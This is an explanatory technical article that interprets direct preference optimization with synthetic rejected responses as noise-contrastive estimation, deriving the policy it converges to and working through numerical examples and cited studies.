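# Preference optimization with synthetic rejected samples as noise-contrastive estimation

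## Preference pairs, direct preference optimization and noise-contrastive estimation

Preference optimization is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. Usually a person or another model has read both responses and picked one. But developers also train on pairs that nobody compared. They take one response from a source they trust, such as human writers or a large model, have a weaker model write the other, and label the weaker model's response the loser because of its source. Such a response is a synthetic loser. Training against synthetic losers is a form of noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), a statistical method that learns a distribution by training a classifier to distinguish samples of that distribution from samples of another, called the noise.

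### Prompts, policies and rewards

A prompt $x$ is the text that a user or developer gives the model, such as a question, and a response $y$ is the text that the model writes back. Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response by multiplying the probabilities of the response's tokens, which are words and word pieces. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and its probability distribution over responses is written $\pi(y\mid x)$.

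Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) normally comes before preference optimization. Developers collect good responses and train the model to give each one a higher probability. While SFT provides only examples to imitate, a preference pair adds a contrast between two responses to the same prompt, a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$.

Learning from the contrast requires some assumption about how winners come about. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a number, its reward $r(x,y)$, and sets the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ to

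$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The log-odds that one response beats another equal the difference of their rewards. With rewards of 2 and 1, the difference is 1, the odds are $e^1 \approx 2.7$ to 1, and the first response wins about 73% of the time. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same 73%. Comparisons between responses to one prompt can therefore determine rewards only up to an additive constant for that prompt, and the derivation below depends on this.

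### The DPO loss

Before 2023 the usual way to use such pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fitted a separate reward model to the pairs and then trained the policy to score well under it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. They kept the RLHF objective, which rewards the policy for good responses and charges it for drifting away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model itself:

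$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the policy and the reference model agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

This problem has an exact solution, and Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on RLHF and post-training, goes through the algebra line by line. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ and gathering both terms under one average turns it into

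$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log w(x,y)\big],\qquad w(x,y)=e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The function $w$ is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum over all responses, $Z(x)$, repairs that and shifts the objective only by a constant. What remains is a KL divergence between the policy and the repaired $w$, so the best policy is the repaired $w$ itself:

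$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

A small $\beta$ lets the policy move far from the reference model. Suppose there are only two possible responses, and the reference model gives the better one a probability of 0.2 and the worse one 0.8. If their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy writes the better response about 40% of the time at $\beta=1$, 65% at $\beta=0.5$, and 99.98% at $\beta=0.1$.

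For real text nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since the sum runs over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by reading the solution backwards, as an expression for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward last term is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, so it cancels. Putting the trainable policy in the place of $\pi^*$ and maximizing the likelihood of the recorded labels gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

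$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

averaged over the training pairs. The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the implicit reward, the score that the policy gives a response by having become more or less likely to write it than the reference model is. At the first training step the policy and the reference are the same model, all implicit rewards are zero, and the loss is $\log 2\approx 0.69$ on every pair. Each update then raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$, where $\hat r$ stands for the implicit reward. The weight is one half at the start. It approaches one where the policy ranks the pair the wrong way round and zero where it already ranks the pair correctly by a wide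 margin.

One step in this derivation assumes that a judge compared the two responses. The Bradley-Terry model describes how the judge comes to prefer one, and $r$ represents whatever the judge values. The loss is just as easy to compute for a pair with a synthetic rejected response, but no judge compared the two, so the Bradley-Terry model does not describe how the pair arose. NCE gives another interpretation of the same formula.

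### Learning a distribution by telling it from noise

In *Noise-contrastive estimation*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010) proposed a way to fit statistical models whose probabilities do not sum to one and whose normalizing sum takes too much computation. The method, which was not designed with preferences in mind, generates artificial noise and trains a logistic regression to distinguish the observed data from the noise.

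Noise-contrastive estimation recovers the data distribution $p$ by training a classifier to distinguish its samples from those of a noise distribution $q$. If a sample $y$ is drawn at random from an equal mix of the two, the probability that it came from the data is $p(y)/(p(y)+q(y))$, and the log-odds are $\log\big(p(y)/q(y)\big)$. A classifier that gets these probabilities right has therefore learned the logarithm of the density ratio, where the ratio is how many times likelier $y$ is under the data than under the noise. The experimenter picked the noise and can compute $q(y)$, so multiplying the ratio by $q(y)$ gives $p(y)$. For example, if the classifier puts the odds for a response at 4 to 1 and the noise source produces that response with probability 0.05, the data distribution must produce it with probability 0.20.

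Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012) proved in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, the objective has a single optimum at the true data density. This solution sums to one even though no constraint requires it. The proof requires the noise to have nonzero probability wherever the data does. For example, noise that takes only negative values can't be used to learn the shape of data that takes only positive values.

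Noise-contrastive estimation builds the classifier from the model being trained. The classifier's probability that a sample is data is the model's density divided by the sum of the model's density and the noise density (Goodfellow, 2014, *On Distinguishability Criteria for Estimating Generative Models*). The model's parameters are the classifier's only adjustable parts, so improving the classifier improves the model.

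Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, set out two versions of the loss for models that, like language models, condition on an input $x$. Both use the same quantity, the model's score for a response minus the log-probability of that response under the noise:

$$G(x,y)=s(x,y)-\log q(y\mid x),$$

where $s$ is the model's log-probability, possibly off by a constant. (Ma and Collins draw the noise without regard to $x$. For a language model, which writes its losers in answer to a prompt, $q$ depends on $x$ too.) The binary loss judges every sample alone. With one real sample $y_0$ and one noise sample $y_1$ it is

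$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{binary}}=-\log\sigma\big(G(x,y_0)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-G(x,y_1)\big).$$

Suppose the model assigns the real sample a probability of 0.20 and the noise distribution assigns it 0.05, while the noise sample gets 0.10 from the model and 0.40 from the noise distribution. The ratios of model to noise probability are 4 and 0.25, so the classifier assigns probability 0.8 to the correct label for each sample. The loss is $-\log 0.8-\log 0.8\approx 0.45$, compared with 1.39 if the classifier assigned probability 0.5 to each label.

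Leaving out the term $\log q$ changes the method a good deal. *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (2026) describes a binary loss that treats texts preferred by human evaluators as real samples and the model's own outputs as noise, but its scores are plain sums of token log-probabilities. For a text of a hundred tokens, such a sum might be $-100$. The noise term is then $\log(1+e^{-100})$, which is practically zero, as is its gradient. The term for the real sample is about 100, the ordinary fine-tuning loss, so a loss of this form in effect trains only on the preferred texts.

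The ranking loss handles the real sample and $K$ noise samples together, and the task is to pick out the real one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ranking}}=-\log\frac{e^{G(x,y_0)}}{\sum_{k=0}^{K}e^{G(x,y_k)}}.$$

Ma and Collins trace this version to work on language modelling by Jozefowicz and colleagues in 2016. The chance that candidate $k$ is the real one is proportional to $p(y_k)$ times the noise probabilities of all the others. Dividing by the product of all the candidates' noise probabilities again leaves a density ratio, $p(y_k)/q(y_k)$. For the two samples above, the model gives the real one a probability of $4/(4+0.25)\approx 0.94$, for a loss of 0.06.

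Adding $\log 2$ to all of the model's scores for this prompt doubles the ratios to 8 and 0.5. This does not change the ranking loss, because the constant factor cancels, just as $Z(x)$ does in DPO. The factor does not cancel in the binary loss, which rises from 0.45 to 0.52.

### One formula with two readings

With a single noise sample the ranking loss simplifies to

$$-\log\frac{e^{G(x,y_0)}}{e^{G(x,y_0)}+e^{G(x,y_1)}}=-\log\sigma\big(G(x,y_0)-G(x,y_1)\big).$$

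This is the DPO loss, with the winner as the real sample, the loser as the noise sample and the implicit reward in place of $G$. When $\beta=1$ and the losers are sampled from the reference model, every term matches, with the policy's log-probability as the score $s$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the noise distribution $q$. The worked example for the ranking loss is then also a DPO example, with the same loss of 0.06. Using another value of $\beta$ or losers from another source keeps the form of the loss but changes the policy that minimizes it.

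Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, write out the identity and interpret the rejected responses as samples that help estimate a normalizing constant. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, derive it from a more general loss for responses with numerical scores.

The algebra holds for any pair, but the statistical interpretation also requires the winner to be drawn from the distribution to be learned and the loser from the noise distribution. Chen, Liu and colleagues assume that the preferred response is a sample from the optimal policy $\pi^*$. This is doubtful for judged pairs. If both responses come from the reference model and a judge keeps the better one, the judge's choice can at most double the probability of any response, while the factor $e^{r/\beta}/Z(x)$ in $\pi^*$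 can be far larger. The loser is not a plain sample from the reference model either, because it is the worse of two. When the loser is synthetic, the developer did take the winner from one source and the loser from another, as the interpretation assumes.

### Who decided that the loser lost

A preference pair can come from a human judge, as when a chatbot shows a user two itineraries for three days in Kyoto and the user clicks on the better one. Large-scale training still uses some human labels. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes pairs that the developers constructed and annotated by hand to teach their model to respect constraints in an instruction, such as a length limit.

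In a second version, the chatbot writes several itineraries, another model grades them, and the best and worst become the pair. This is still a judged pair, with an AI as the judge. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical recipe. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b graded most candidate responses from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, and the developers took the highest-scoring candidate as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser. They discarded pairs where one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that length would not determine the winner. Lambert notes that most DPO today relies on labels from a strong model, and he calls such data synthetic because of those labels. The term "synthetic loser" is narrower and excludes these pairs, because the AI judge did compare the responses.

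In the third version, a travel editor writes one itinerary and a small model writes another, and the editor's is labeled the winner without anyone comparing the two. The developers of Index SLM tested a scheme of this kind for their safety data, with human-written refusals as winners and the fine-tuned model's own answers to the same unsafe requests as losers. They chose a different scheme, in which the model itself wrote the winning refusals, because the human-written ones made it refuse too much and forget other skills. Models can also write both responses. Lambert describes pairs in which the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the winner and the 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the loser, an approach used for the open model Olmo 3. What follows is about pairs with synthetic losers and discusses judged pairs only for comparison.

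The same two responses can be labelled by a judge or by their source, and the choice can affect the trained model. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) compares the two methods on 60,000 prompts, each with one response from Gemma-2-9B-IT and one from the weaker Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one dataset a reward model picked the winner, and in the other Gemma's response always won. The reward model preferred Gemma's response only about 70% of the time. Huang and Goyal trained a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with DPO on each dataset. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares the model's answers with those of GPT-4, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 14.2% to 20.0% with the reward model's labels and fell to 10.3% with the source labels. For the larger Llama 2 7B, the gap was under one point. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the small model did slightly better with the source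 labels, at 14.9% against 13.6%.

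## What the model converges to when the losers are generated

DPO matches noise-contrastive estimation term by term only when $\beta=1$ and the losers come from the reference model. Training runs often use a much smaller $\beta$, and many take their losers from some other model. The policy still has a definite target in these cases. If the winners for a prompt come from a distribution $p$ and the losers come independently from a distribution $q$, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

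$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ again makes the probabilities sum to one. Training multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a power of the density ratio $p/q$. Responses with a higher density ratio gain probability relative to responses with a lower one, and a smaller $\beta$ makes this relative gain larger.

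### Deriving the optimum

Take one prompt and two different responses, $a$ and $b$. The two can form a training pair in two ways. Either $a$ came from the winner source and $b$ from the loser source, which happens with probability $p(a)\,q(b)$, or the reverse happened, with probability $p(b)\,q(a)$. Let $f$ be any function that scores responses, and let $t=f(a)-f(b)$. These two responses then contribute

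$$-p(a)\,q(b)\log\sigma(t)-p(b)\,q(a)\log\sigma(-t)$$

to the expected loss. Setting the derivative with respect to $t$ to zero gives $e^{t}=p(a)q(b)/\big(p(b)q(a)\big)$, or

$$t=\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}-\log\frac{p(b)}{q(b)}.$$

The best score difference is therefore the log-odds that $a$ is the winner, given that the pair consists of $a$ and $b$.

Every pair of responses has its own best difference, and a single scoring function has to satisfy all of them at once. This is possible here because the right-hand side has one term that depends only on $a$ and one that depends only on $b$. The best score is

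$$f^*(x,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ can be any function of the prompt, since the loss depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt. DPO uses the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as its score. Setting this equal to $f^*$, dividing by $\beta$ and exponentiating gives the formula for $\pi^*$, and the requirement that probabilities sum to one fixes the constant.

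*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives essentially this proof for its Theorem 5.4, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. Its method, SPIN, trains a model to prefer the answers in a fine-tuning dataset to answers it generated itself, so the loser source and the reference are the same model. *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression for image generators in its Theorem 3.3. It uses the binary loss, in which constants do not cancel, so for $\beta\neq 1$ the result is exact only at one particular weight on the loser term.

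Both theorems assume that the reference model generated the losers. The more general formula follows from a construction by Chen, Liu and colleagues, who fit the distribution proportional to $q\,(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{\beta}$ to the winners. Setting this distribution equal to $p$ and solving for $\pi$ gives the optimum above. So a reweighted version of the loser distribution converges to the winner distribution, and the policy itself equals $p$ only in special cases.

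The SPIN proof also gives the lowest average loss that training can reach, which is $\log 2$ minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the pair in its true order and the pair with its members swapped. If winners and losers come from the same distribution, the divergence is zero, so the loss can't fall below its starting value of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and the best policy is the reference model. If the two sources never produce the same text, the divergence is $\log 2$ and the lowest loss is zero. A training loss close to zero thus indicates either that the sources are very easy to tell apart or that the model has memorized its pairs.

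### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The winner source produces them with probabilities $p=(0.5,\,0.3,\,0.2)$. The losers come from the reference model, with $q=\pi_{\text{ref}}=(0.25,\,0.25,\,0.5)$. The density ratios are then 2, 1.2 and 0.4. (The numbers in this example, and in its variations below, come from applying the formulas and not from a published experiment.)

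A pair has A as the winner and C as the loser with probability $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, and the reverse with probability $0.2\times0.25=0.05$. The odds are 5 to 1, the same as the ratio of 2 to 0.4. The lowest possible average loss is about 0.59, so even a perfectly trained policy would improve only modestly on the initial 0.69. This is partly because 30% of the pairs contain the same response twice, and no policy can do better than 0.69 on those.

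The optimal policy depends on $\beta$ and on the reference model:

| Reference model | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same as loser source | 2 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| same as loser source | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| same as loser source | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| same as loser source | 0.1 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| same as winner source | 1 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| same as winner source | 0.1 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.000 |

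At $\beta=0.1$ the policy almost always writes A, although half of the winners in the training data are B or C. B is more common among winners than among losers (its density ratio is above 1), yet its probability falls from 0.25 in the reference model to 0.006. Raising the density ratios to the tenth power increases A's lead over B from a factor of 1.7 to 165.

### Losers from the reference model

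When the reference model writes the losers, the optimum simplifies to

$$\pi^*\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-1/\beta}\;p^{\,1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta=1$ the reference model drops out and the policy converges to $p$. Supervised fine-tuning on the winners has the same target, because its loss is also lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of the training data. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, the losers would make no difference to the result, so any advantage over fine-tuning has to come from the limits of real models. Zheng and colleagues point to one such limit, the model's capacity. Maximum-likelihood training severely penalizes a model that gives a training example too little probability, so a model that can't fit the data spreads its probability too widely. A loss that contrasts data with the model's own samples also lowers the probability of samples it produces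 too often.

For other values of $\beta$ it helps to take logarithms:

$$\log\pi^*=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}+\frac{1}{\beta}\big(\log p-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)+\text{constant}.$$

In log-probabilities, the optimum lies on the straight line from the reference model through the winner distribution. With $\beta=2$ it is halfway to the winner distribution, and with $\beta=0.5$ it is twice as far from the reference model as the winner distribution is. Zheng and colleagues use the term overshooting when the optimum lies beyond the winner distribution, which happens whenever $\beta$ is below 1.

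Published runs tend to be well inside this range. Chen, Deng and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ until their last round, and Zheng and colleagues typically used values between 0.01 and 0.1, which correspond to exponents of 10 to 100. Zheng and colleagues chose small values because the log-likelihood of an image can be in the thousands, and without a small multiplier the logistic function saturates and its gradient vanishes. They also stopped each round before the optimum, at the checkpoint with the best image quality, because they report that training on this loss gives useful gradients early on but does not end at the data distribution.

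The overshoot complicates comparisons with supervised fine-tuning. The starting model for SPIN, a fine-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, averaged 58.14 on six benchmarks. One more epoch of fine-tuning on the same dataset lowered the average to 57.23, while one round of SPIN on part of that dataset raised it to 60.80. But at $\beta=0.1$ the two methods have different targets, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the gain came from the contrast with the losers and how much from a target that overshoots $p$.

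### Other choices of reference model

Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the winners before they start preference optimization. With enough fine-tuning the reference comes close to $p$. If a different, weaker model then writes the losers, the optimum is

$$\pi^*\propto p\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

No finite $\beta$ makes this equal to $p$ unless $p$ and $q are the same. The policy starts at the winner distribution and moves further from the losers. Even $\beta=1$ overshoots $p$, and in the three-response example it produces the same policy as $\beta=0.5$ with the loser source as the reference. A developer who fine-tunes on the winners first and keeps $\beta$ unchanged is therefore training toward a more extreme policy than one who does not.

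Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction on synthetic data in *Differential Information*. They gave the reference model random scores over a fixed set of classes, chose a sharper or flatter version of the reference as the target policy, and constructed the loser distribution $q$ for which the formula predicts that DPO with $\beta=1$ will reach that target. DPO converged to the target and came closer to it than four other preference losses did. Because all the assumptions hold by construction, the experiment checks the algebra and the optimizer but provides little evidence about text.

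Zheng and colleagues note a link to guidance, a family of techniques for sharpening the output of image generators. Some of these techniques sample from $p_\theta\,(p_\theta/p_\phi)^w$, where $p_\theta$ is a good model, $p_\phi$ is a degraded one and $w$ is a strength the user picks. When the reference equals $p$, the optimum has this form with $w=1/\beta$, so $\beta=0.1$ gives a strength of 10.

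The reference can also differ from both sources, as it did for Olmo 3, where two Qwen3 models wrote the winners and the losers. The policy then need not end up near the winner distribution. If $p$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stay as in the example, $\beta=1$, and a third model writes the losers with $q=(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.1)$, the density ratios become 0.83, 1 and 2, and the optimal policy is about $(0.14,\,0.17,\,0.69)$. It writes C more than two thirds of the time, although C makes up only a fifth of the winners, because C was rare among the losers and already likely under the reference model.

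### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes unlimited data, in which $a$ and $b$ are compared many times, each sometimes wins, and the ratio of their wins gives the odds. Real datasets often have one winner and one loser per prompt, each hundreds of tokens long, so the same two texts almost never appear twice, let alone with the labels reversed. On such a dataset, no finite gap between winner and loser minimizes the loss, because widening the gap lowers the loss on every pair. The formula applies only to the extent that the network can't fit each pair separately and has to learn patterns that many prompts share. It becomes less accurate the longer a developer trains on a small dataset.

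The model must also be able to represent the optimum, which is an explicit condition of Theorem 5.4 in the SPIN paper. A small $\beta$ makes this condition harder to meet, because the target then differs more from anything the model has learned so far.

Finally, the supports of the distributions have to overlap. If the winner source can produce a response that the loser source never produces, the density ratio is infinite and no finite score is optimal. A response that appears only among the losers has a ratio of zero, and its best score is minus infinity. Won and colleagues rule out both problems by assuming that every distribution gives every response a nonzero probability. Language models formally satisfy this, but common sampling settings discard unlikely tokens, which gives many responses a probability of exactly zero. Even without such settings, a response to which the loser source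 gives a probability of $10^{-40}$ will in practice never appear in a sample.

Zheng and colleagues prove a bound for the binary loss at $\beta=1$ that can be used to estimate how much weak overlap matters. The KL divergence from $p$ to the policy is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}^*}$, where $\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}^*$ is the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible one. The constant grows with the largest ratio $p/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and is at least 14 if some response is 100 times likelier under $p$ than under the reference model. A loss within 0.01 of the optimum then guarantees, at best, only that the divergence is below about 1.4. For long texts, the ratios can be many orders of magnitude larger, which makes the bound useless.

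### Judged pairs have a different optimum

The same calculation gives a different result when a judge compares the responses. Suppose both responses come from one distribution $\mu$, and the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model with reward $r$. The probability of drawing $a$ and $b$ and having $a$ win is proportional to $\mu(a)\mu(b)\,\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$, and the probability of drawing them and having $b$ win is proportional to $\mu(a)\mu(b)\,\sigma(r(b)-r(a))$. The shared factor $\mu(a)\mu(b)$ cancels from the odds, so the best score is $r$ plus a constant, and the policy converges to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$ whatever $\mu$ is. The label depends only on the two texts, so changing $\mu$ affects how often a comparison appears in the data but not its expected outcome.

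With synthetic losers, the density ratio takes the place of $e^r$. Won and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show that, given one independent draw from each source in unknown order, the probability that $a$ is the winner is exactly a Bradley-Terry probability with reward $\log(p/q)$. This result follows from how the pairs are generated, whereas for judged pairs the Bradley-Terry model is an assumption about how people choose. But the reward describes the sources and need not agree with what raters value. It also changes when the developer replaces the loser source. In the example, C had the lowest reward of the three responses when the reference model wrote the losers and the highest when the third model did, a reversal that could not happen with Bradley-Terry judges.

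This independence from $\mu$ holds only for responses that $\mu$ can produce, and only if the Bradley-Terry model is right. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that if the dataset contains no high-reward responses, the data may not determine the reward in that region at all. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses judges whose preferences no single reward can describe. For such judges, DPO finds the scores that reproduce each response's average win rate against opponents from $\mu$, and this average depends on $\mu$.

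A cycle of preferences shows this dependence. Suppose judges prefer A to B 80% of the time, B to C 80% of the time, and C to A 80% of the time. If $\mu$ is uniform, every response wins half of its comparisons and all three get the same score. If 80% of the sampled responses are B and 10% each are A and C, the average win rates are 71% for A, 50% for B and 29% for C, so the scores rank A first and C last even though the judges' preferences have not changed.

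### Re-pairing judged winners and losers

Some datasets fall between the two kinds. A developer might collect many judged comparisons for one prompt, put the winners in one pool and the losers in another, and draw new pairs at random from the two pools. A judge has assessed every response but has not compared the two responses in a new pair. The following calculation, which does not come from a published source, shows the effect.

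Let $s(y)$ be the average win rate of response $y$ against opponents from $\mu$. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

$$s(y)=\sum_{b}\mu(b)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(b)\big).$$

The winner pool then contains $y$ with probability $2\mu(y)s(y)$ and the loser pool contains it with probability $2\mu(y)(1-s(y))$. The new pairs are independent draws from the two pools, so the best score is the log of the density ratio:

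$$f^*(y)=\log\frac{s(y)}{1-s(y)}+\text{constant}.$$

Re-pairing preserves the order of the rewards, because a response with a higher reward has a higher average win rate, but it does not preserve the distances between them. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and $\mu$ is uniform, the average win rates are about 70%, 50% and 30%, and the range of scores shrinks from 2 to 1.73. If 80% of the sampled responses are the best one and the other two make up 10% each, the range is 1.82. Re-pairing can never widen the gap between two responses, because averaging over opponents brings the win rates closer together. In practice it acts somewhat like a larger $\beta$, by an amount that depends on which responses the developer sampled.

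### When the loser depends on the winner

So far the winner and the loser have been independent draws for a given prompt. Some forms of dependence do no harm. Suppose a developer discards pairs in which the two responses differ too much in length, as the developers of LLM-jp-4 did. This rule treats $a$ and $b$ alike, so it removes the same share of pairs in either order and leaves the odds unchanged. A rule that the winner must be the longer response would change them. (A symmetric rule can still cause trouble if it splits the responses into groups that never meet in a pair, because nothing then determines the scores of one group relative to the other.)

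Losers that someone makes by editing the winner are a more serious matter. A program might insert a wrong number into a correct solution, or a model might rewrite a good answer to make it worse. Let $k(b\mid a)$ be the probability that editing $a$ produces $b$. The pair has $a$ as the winner with probability $p(a)\,k(b\mid a)$ and $b$ as the winner with probability $p(b)\,k(a\mid b)$, so the best score difference is

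$$\log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}+\log\frac{k(b\mid a)}{k(a\mid b)}.$$

Ceylan and Gutmann (2018) derived this expression in *Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models*, for a variant of noise-contrastive estimation in which the noise samples are altered copies of the data. Their loss includes the second term explicitly, so the model learns only $\log p$. The DPO loss omits it, and the effect depends on the kind of edit.

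If edits from $a$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $a$ are equally likely, the second term is zero, and the best score is $\log p$ plus a constant, which does not depend on $q$. Substituting the implicit reward gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,p^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=1$ this is about $(0.42,\,0.25,\,0.33)$ in the three-response example, which matches neither the winner distribution nor the reference. To recover $p$ from symmetric edits, the developer would have to drop the reference model from the loss and use $\log\pi$ as the score.

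When one direction is more likely than the other, the second term usually can't be split into a part for $a$ and a part for $b$. When it can't, no scoring function can give every pair its best difference. The policy then converges to a compromise that depends on how often each pair occurs, and the formula for $\pi^*$ does not apply.

A program that inserts errors typically turns correct solutions into wrong ones and never the reverse, so $k(a\mid b)=0$ and the best score difference is infinite. Ceylan and Gutmann exclude this case by requiring that the reverse edit have a nonzero probability. In DPO, the gap between the two implicit rewards keeps growing as long as training continues. The updates weaken as the gap grows, but their weight never reaches zero, and at a gap of 5 it is 0.007. The learning rate and the number of steps determine where the policy ends up, and $\beta$ no longer fixes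 an endpoint.

Edited losers can still help, because their resemblance to the winners makes the classifier's task informative. Ceylan and Gutmann estimated a model whose data lie close to a thin ring in five dimensions. Independent noise fell mostly inside the ring, where there were hardly any data, and using small random shifts of the data points instead reduced the estimation error by about a factor of ten. But each shift was as likely as its reverse, whereas a program that inserts errors does not also remove them. Adding independent losers to the dataset does not necessarily bound the gap either, because that requires pairs in which the flawed text wins, and there are none if the source of winners never makes the error.

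## Choosing where the losers come from

With synthetic losers, DPO learns the reward $\log(p/q)$, where $p$ is the distribution of winners and $q$ is the distribution of losers. The developer chooses both. Changing the source of the losers can reverse which of two responses gets the higher reward, even when every winner stays the same.

In the three-response example, the winner source produces A, B and C with probabilities $p=(0.5,\,0.3,\,0.2)$. If losers are drawn with probabilities $(0.25,\,0.25,\,0.5)$, the density ratios are 2, 1.2 and 0.4, so the reward ranks A first, then B, then C. If they are drawn with probabilities $(0.5,\,0.25,\,0.25)$, the ratios are 1, 1.2 and 0.8, and the reward ranks B above A. A is still the most common winner, but it is just as common among losers as among winners, so seeing A doesn't help a classifier tell which source it came from.

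How much this changes the policy depends on $\beta$. Suppose the developer first fine-tuned the reference model on the winners, so that $\pi_{\text{ref}}=p$. With the second loser source and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy produces A 49% of the time and B 35%. B becomes more likely than A when $\beta$ falls below about 0.36, and at $\beta=0.1$ the policy produces B 78% of the time and A 21%. With the first loser source and the same $\beta$ of 0.1, it would produce A more than 99% of the time.

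In general, training neither rewards a strength nor penalizes a flaw that the winner and loser sources share, because shared traits cancel in the ratio of the two sources' densities. The choice of loser source therefore determines which traits remain in that ratio.

### The model's own samples and its older checkpoints

A developer can sample one response per prompt from the model about to be trained and pair it with a winner from a trusted source, as SPIN does. The log-ratio is then positive for responses that the model writes less often than the trusted source does and negative for those it writes more often, so the reward covers the model's current errors.

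If the developer samples these losers once, before training, they come from the reference model, and any $\beta$ below 1 makes the optimum overshoot the winner distribution. The result is different if the developer keeps drawing fresh losers from the policy as it changes. Where training settles, $q$ equals the policy itself. Substituting $q=\pi^*$ into the formula for the optimum and solving gives

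$$\pi^*\propto p^{\,1/(1+\beta)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta/(1+\beta)}.$$

A small $\beta$ now brings the policy close to $p$ instead of far beyond it. With the reference model at $(0.25,\,0.25,\,0.5)$ and $\beta=0.1$, the policy settles at about $(0.48,\,0.30,\,0.22)$. With the same reference model and $\beta$, drawing losers from the frozen reference leads to a policy that produces A 99.4% of the time.

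*What Matters in Data for DPO?* reaches a similar conclusion by analyzing the gradient. Its Theorem 4.5 assumes that the winners are fixed, the losers are sampled from the current policy and $\beta$ is small. The implicit rewards are then close to zero, so every pair has a weight of about one half. The losers' contribution to the gradient averages to zero because probabilities sum to one. This leaves the gradient of the supervised fine-tuning loss on the winners, times $\beta/2$, plus a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model. The approximation is doubtful for long responses, where a log-ratio of 30 gives an implicit reward of 3 even at $\beta=0.1$.

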